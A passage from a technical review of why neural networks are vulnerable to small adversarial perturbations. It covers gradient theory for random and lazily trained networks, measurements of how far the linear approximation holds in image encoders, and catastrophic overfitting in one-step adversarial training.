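Their proof expands the derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate as a sum over all paths from that coordinate to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise. Contributions from different paths are uncorrelated, so the expected squared derivative is the sum of their expected squares. In each of these, a unit with m inputs contributes a factor of 2/m from the weight and 1/2 from the ReLU, or 1/m in total, which is also the chance that a random walk going backwards through the network chooses a particular input of that unit. Multiplying these factors along a path gives the chance that the walk follows it, and these chances add up to 1 over all paths from all input coordinates. The expected squared length of the gradient is therefore the same, up to a constant factor, for every architecture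 and every input dimension d. The image's length grows as √d and the gradient's does not, so the relative size of the perturbation needed falls as 1/√d.

These results need not hold after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested them on trained networks. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a convolutional network with the same number of parameters at each size. On held-out images, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's coordinates still grew in proportion to √d, as the theory predicts for a gradient of constant length. Vulnerability to a multi-step attack grew with it. This growth came from the networks rather than the data, because the enlarged images contain no new information and a network that averaged the copies of each pixel would have been no more vulnerable than before.

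During training, the gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap between the two scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation. Training on adversarial examples weakened the dependence on dimension, and strong enough adversarial training removed it but somewhat reduced accuracy.

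They also took their results as evidence for the linear approximation itself, because the average gradient size almost determined the vulnerability to iterative attacks across many networks and training methods. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the relation would be just as tight if the actual change in every network were half of what its gradient predicted.

### Trained digit classifiers and many small steps

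Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units in each hidden layer, to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the digits to length 28, so that the benchmark ‖x‖/√d equals 1. They then used gradient descent to search for an adversarial perturbation of each of 1,000 examples, and for most of them found one at most a few units long, or roughly a tenth of the input's length.

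The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because their weights are no longer random and their hidden layers all have the same width. The experiment therefore adds evidence that the predicted distance still holds after training, at least to within a small factor. But the attack recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can succeed even if the gradient changes direction, and its success isn't evidence of linearity. A test of linearity would have to cover the whole distance in one step, or compare the distance found with the linear prediction |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ at the original input x.

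### Weights that stay near their random start

In a very wide network, training can fit the data while moving each weight vector only slightly, because many small changes that agree with one another add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this lazy training. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that a single gradient step still works on such networks. They use inputs of length 1. In the scaling used here, their result for one hidden layer assumes that

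- no weight vector w_l has moved by more than C₀/√(dk) from its random start, for a constant C₀, and
- the width k lies between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24), and is also at least a constant times log(1/γ).

For a fixed input, with probability at least 1 − γ over the random initialization, a gradient step of order 1 then flips the sign of the network's output simultaneously for all weights that satisfy the first condition. This holds regardless of the training procedure or data, so even adversarial training can't produce a robust network within this set. So for any distribution of inputs of the standard length, with high probability over the initialization, at least 90 per cent of inputs admit such a perturbation.

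The same three premises must be checked as before. Moving w_l by C₀/√(dk) changes its pre-activation at x by at most C₀/√k, so all k units together change the output by at most C₀. Only units whose initial pre-activation is within C₀/√k of zero can have changed state at x. This set depends only on the initial weights and x, so one bound on its size covers every possible outcome of training. With 10,000 units and C₀ = 10, it contains about 8 per cent of the layer. The steady-gradient premise is the hardest to prove, because the weights and the input now both move.

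This theorem, like those for random networks, is asymptotic. With 784 inputs, the lower limit on the width is about 9 million units. If the constant in front of exp(d^0.24), the upper limit, were 1, a network could satisfy both limits only with more than about 3 million inputs.

Wang and colleagues trained one-layer networks with 1,000 to 100,000 units to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1, at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training when any weight vector reached the limit on its distance from its starting value, with C₀ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1 per cent. The smallest gradient step that flipped the answer, relative to the input's length, still fell as 1/√d. This relative step size grew with C₀, so networks whose weights had moved farther from their starting values were harder to attack.

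They then trained networks adversarially while forcing the weights to stay within the limit. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped sharply to zero once the perturbation's length passed about 5. With 784 inputs and a perturbation of length 5.6, the attack succeeded on every image when C₀ was below about 25, but the networks could resist it completely when C₀ was slightly higher.

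With 1,000 units, a limit of C₀ = 25 allows each weight vector to move by less than 3 per cent of its length. A rough calculation shows why such small movements can be enough to make a network robust. With half the units active, coordinated movements of this size can shift the output by up to C₀/2, or about 12, compared with about 0.7 from the random initialization. They lengthen the gradient much less, from 0.71 to at most about 0.84. The predicted distance to a sign change can therefore reach about 15, more than half the length of the input. For C₀ = 10 it can reach about 7, not far from the measured 5. These networks may thus have become robust without becoming less linear, because training raised the output relative to the gradient. At 784 inputs, a constant of 25 is nearly as large as √d = 28, so the theorem's distinction between quantities of order 1 and of order √d is of little use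 here.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, gave each one-step perturbation in a dataset the label of its image and asked whether a linear classifier could separate them. At initialisation, a linear classifier can do so with high probability. The separating direction is the sum Σ a_l w_l from earlier, which makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the gradient at almost any input. They proved that this direction still separates the perturbations when the network's weights have stayed near their initial values.

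When ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001, its weights stayed fairly close to initialisation. A linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly throughout training, although no linear classifier could fit the images themselves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the separation became weaker, partly because the perturbations came from the gradient of the training loss. That gradient depends on the last-layer error signal, which carries less information about the label once the network fits the data, regardless of any change in the gradients of the network's output. The perturbations were still easier to classify than the images at this higher learning rate.

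### Weights that move far

Once the weights have moved far from their initial values, a proof can no longer rely on the independence of the random draws, but it can use what is known about where training ends. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, did this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and biases. Their inputs fall into K clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and every cluster has a single label. They used a known result that if gradient flow on the usual classification losses reaches a small enough training loss, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a margin problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 with the right sign.

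They proved that every such network classifies new examples well but is easy to attack. A perturbation along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, changes the predicted label of most inputs. If both labels have a fixed share of the clusters, the perturbation's length is at most of order √(d/K). The same direction works for all inputs, up to sign, and for all networks to which gradient flow can converge. This accounts for perturbations that transfer from one network to another, which the shared direction in a random network cannot explain. The result holds at any width and for any initialisation.

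Frei and colleagues constructed a robust network for the same data. It has one hidden unit per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the unit inactive on inputs from other clusters. Only one unit is active near a given input, so the output responds only to movement in the direction of that cluster's centre, and changing the output's sign takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. The trained network responds to movement along all K centres at once, much as a linear classifier would. Its gradient is about √K times longer, but its output is the same size.

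These trained networks are vulnerable because training makes them use every cluster at every input, which makes the gradient long. In random networks, the gradient is long because of random weights unrelated to the data. The distances predicted for the two kinds of network agree only when K is close to d, and with few clusters the guaranteed perturbation is not small. The assumptions are also hard to meet at ordinary sizes. With 784 input dimensions, exactly perpendicular centres and clusters of radius about 1, they allow only two clusters. The proof compares the network with a linear classifier, but it doesn't show that the gradient is steady or that a step along it succeeds.

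### How far the linear prediction holds in trained image networks

In November 2026, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues published *How Local Is Local Enough?*, a direct measurement of the steady-gradient premise in modern image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector of features. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs by increasing distances and compared the change in the features with the linear prediction. Their "departure scale" is the distance at which the squared length of the response first differed from the prediction by about 10 per cent, or at which the average cosine between the two fell below 0.9. They give it in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change of 1/255 of the full range per pixel.

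Across the seven trained encoders, the median departure scale along random directions ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, to 0.31 for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. In six of the seven, it was smaller than the error from rounding pixels to whole grey levels.

By the same criteria, a wide random ReLU network with one hidden layer and many outputs would stop being approximately linear only when the perturbation reached about half the input's norm ‖x‖, which is tens of grey levels per pixel. The trained encoders stop being approximately linear at distances at least a hundred times shorter, close to the size of the perturbations in the theory. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with typical values around half the range, the benchmark ‖x‖/√d is about a third of a grey level per pixel. Over that distance the gradient of a one-layer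 random network changes by about 4 per cent, while most trained encoders have already left their linear regime.

Depth explains some of the difference, and training explains the rest. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured three architectures before and after training:

| Encoder | Median departure scale, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.26 grey levels | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 13.2 | 0.12 |
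| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 6.9 | 0.16 |

In a family of untrained residual networks with 8 to 218 layers, the departure scale was almost exactly inversely proportional to depth. The infinite-width estimate for plain ReLU networks gives the same relationship, because it depends on the product of the depth and the angle between the two inputs. The agreement is encouraging, although the estimate ignores the residual networks' skip connections. After training, the departure scale hardly depended on depth.

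Most of the drop in departure scale happened early in training. In a ConvNeXt-T trained for 128 passes over ImageNet, the scale was still above 13 grey levels after a third of the first pass. It was 1.4 by the end of that pass and 0.17 at the end of training. What the network learns also matters, since small networks trained on shuffled labels had departure scales 2.5 to 3.2 times as large as those of networks trained on the true labels.

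The features departed from the linear prediction even sooner along the direction in which that prediction is largest. For a perturbation of about one grey level in that direction, the features moved by at most 18 per cent of the predicted distance. This fits the large gradient changes that Sotoudeh and Thakur found along the path from an input to its one-step adversarial example.

### Does one step still flip the answer?

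A response can differ from the prediction by more than 10 per cent and still be linear enough for the attack to work, because the single-step argument holds for any relative gradient change below 1 if the step is long enough. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, provides a stricter test. At each iteration it treats the classifier as linear and moves to the nearest predicted boundary, overshooting by 2 per cent to make sure of crossing it. The first step would always succeed on an exactly linear classifier, but Szymkowiak and colleagues found that on four ImageNet classifiers it changed the label of only 8.5 to 39.4 per cent of images.

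This refutation is weaker than it looks, because the 2 per cent margin is very narrow. At the end of the first step, the difference between the two classes' scores had moved by 66 to 94 per cent of the predicted amount for the median image. If that share held a little farther out, a step 10 to 50 per cent longer would have been enough. The share probably declines with distance, but not immediately. ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, takes a single gradient-based step of 0.357 grey levels, about three to six times as long as DeepFool's typical first step. Its score changed by 31 to 64 per cent of the predicted amount for the median image, and in the predicted direction for at least 97.8 per cent of images. The two methods follow different scores and directions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, one moderately longer step would probably flip many of these classifiers,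 even though the gradient predicts the size of the change badly.

This is consistent with the high error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues obtained with a single step, since their steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much longer than one grey level.

### Networks trained against one-step attacks

The clearest failures of linearity come from networks trained to resist the gradient step. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adding one-step adversarial examples to the training data makes a network somewhat robust to one-step attacks. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Madry and co-workers later found that attacks with several steps still succeed against such networks.

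A nearly linear network is unlikely to behave like this. If the gradient changes by at most a third of its length within the permitted distance, a gradient step changes the output by at least two thirds of the amount the linear approximation predicts, and no perturbation of the same length changes it by more than four thirds of that amount. The best attack is then at most twice as effective as a gradient step. For such a network to resist the gradient step but be fooled by the best attack on nearly every image, almost all its outputs would have to lie in the narrow range where this factor of two matters. Much more plausibly, the gradient at the input has become a bad guide to the output a short distance away.

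The change can be abrupt. *SORA* (2026) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to zero within a few passes over the data while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rises quickly. Training has changed the network's gradients so that the one-step attack fails, but adversarial examples still exist. The steep ripple in the section on convolutional networks makes a gradient step fail in the same way.

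Whether the collapse happens depends on step size and partly on chance. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) cites failures in networks trained from scratch with changes of 7 grey levels per pixel, far outside the linear regime of the encoders above. When training started from an already trained network, failures appeared only at 16 grey levels. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a control run with the one-step attack collapsed for one of three random seeds, even though it added random noise to the images before each step, a common precaution.

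Researchers don't agree on the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores. Other work treats the loss of local linearity as the problem and adds a penalty to preserve linearity. The two explanations are compatible, because a network trained on only one kind of perturbation can become nonlinear along those directions and remain vulnerable along the rest.

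Adversarial training can also produce real robustness by shortening the network's gradients, apparently without making the network more linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained against perturbations of increasing length. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, while the response that the gradient predicts for a random perturbation shrank about fortyfold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found the same cause of robustness in smaller networks.

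Input gradients can be both small and unstable. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. The classifiers trained by reinforcement learning had smaller input gradients, and the gradient's direction changed much more during a multi-step attack. A smaller gradient can move the decision boundary farther from the input if the output stays the same size. The changing direction only makes the boundary harder to find, and an attacker who doesn't rely on gradients may still reach it.
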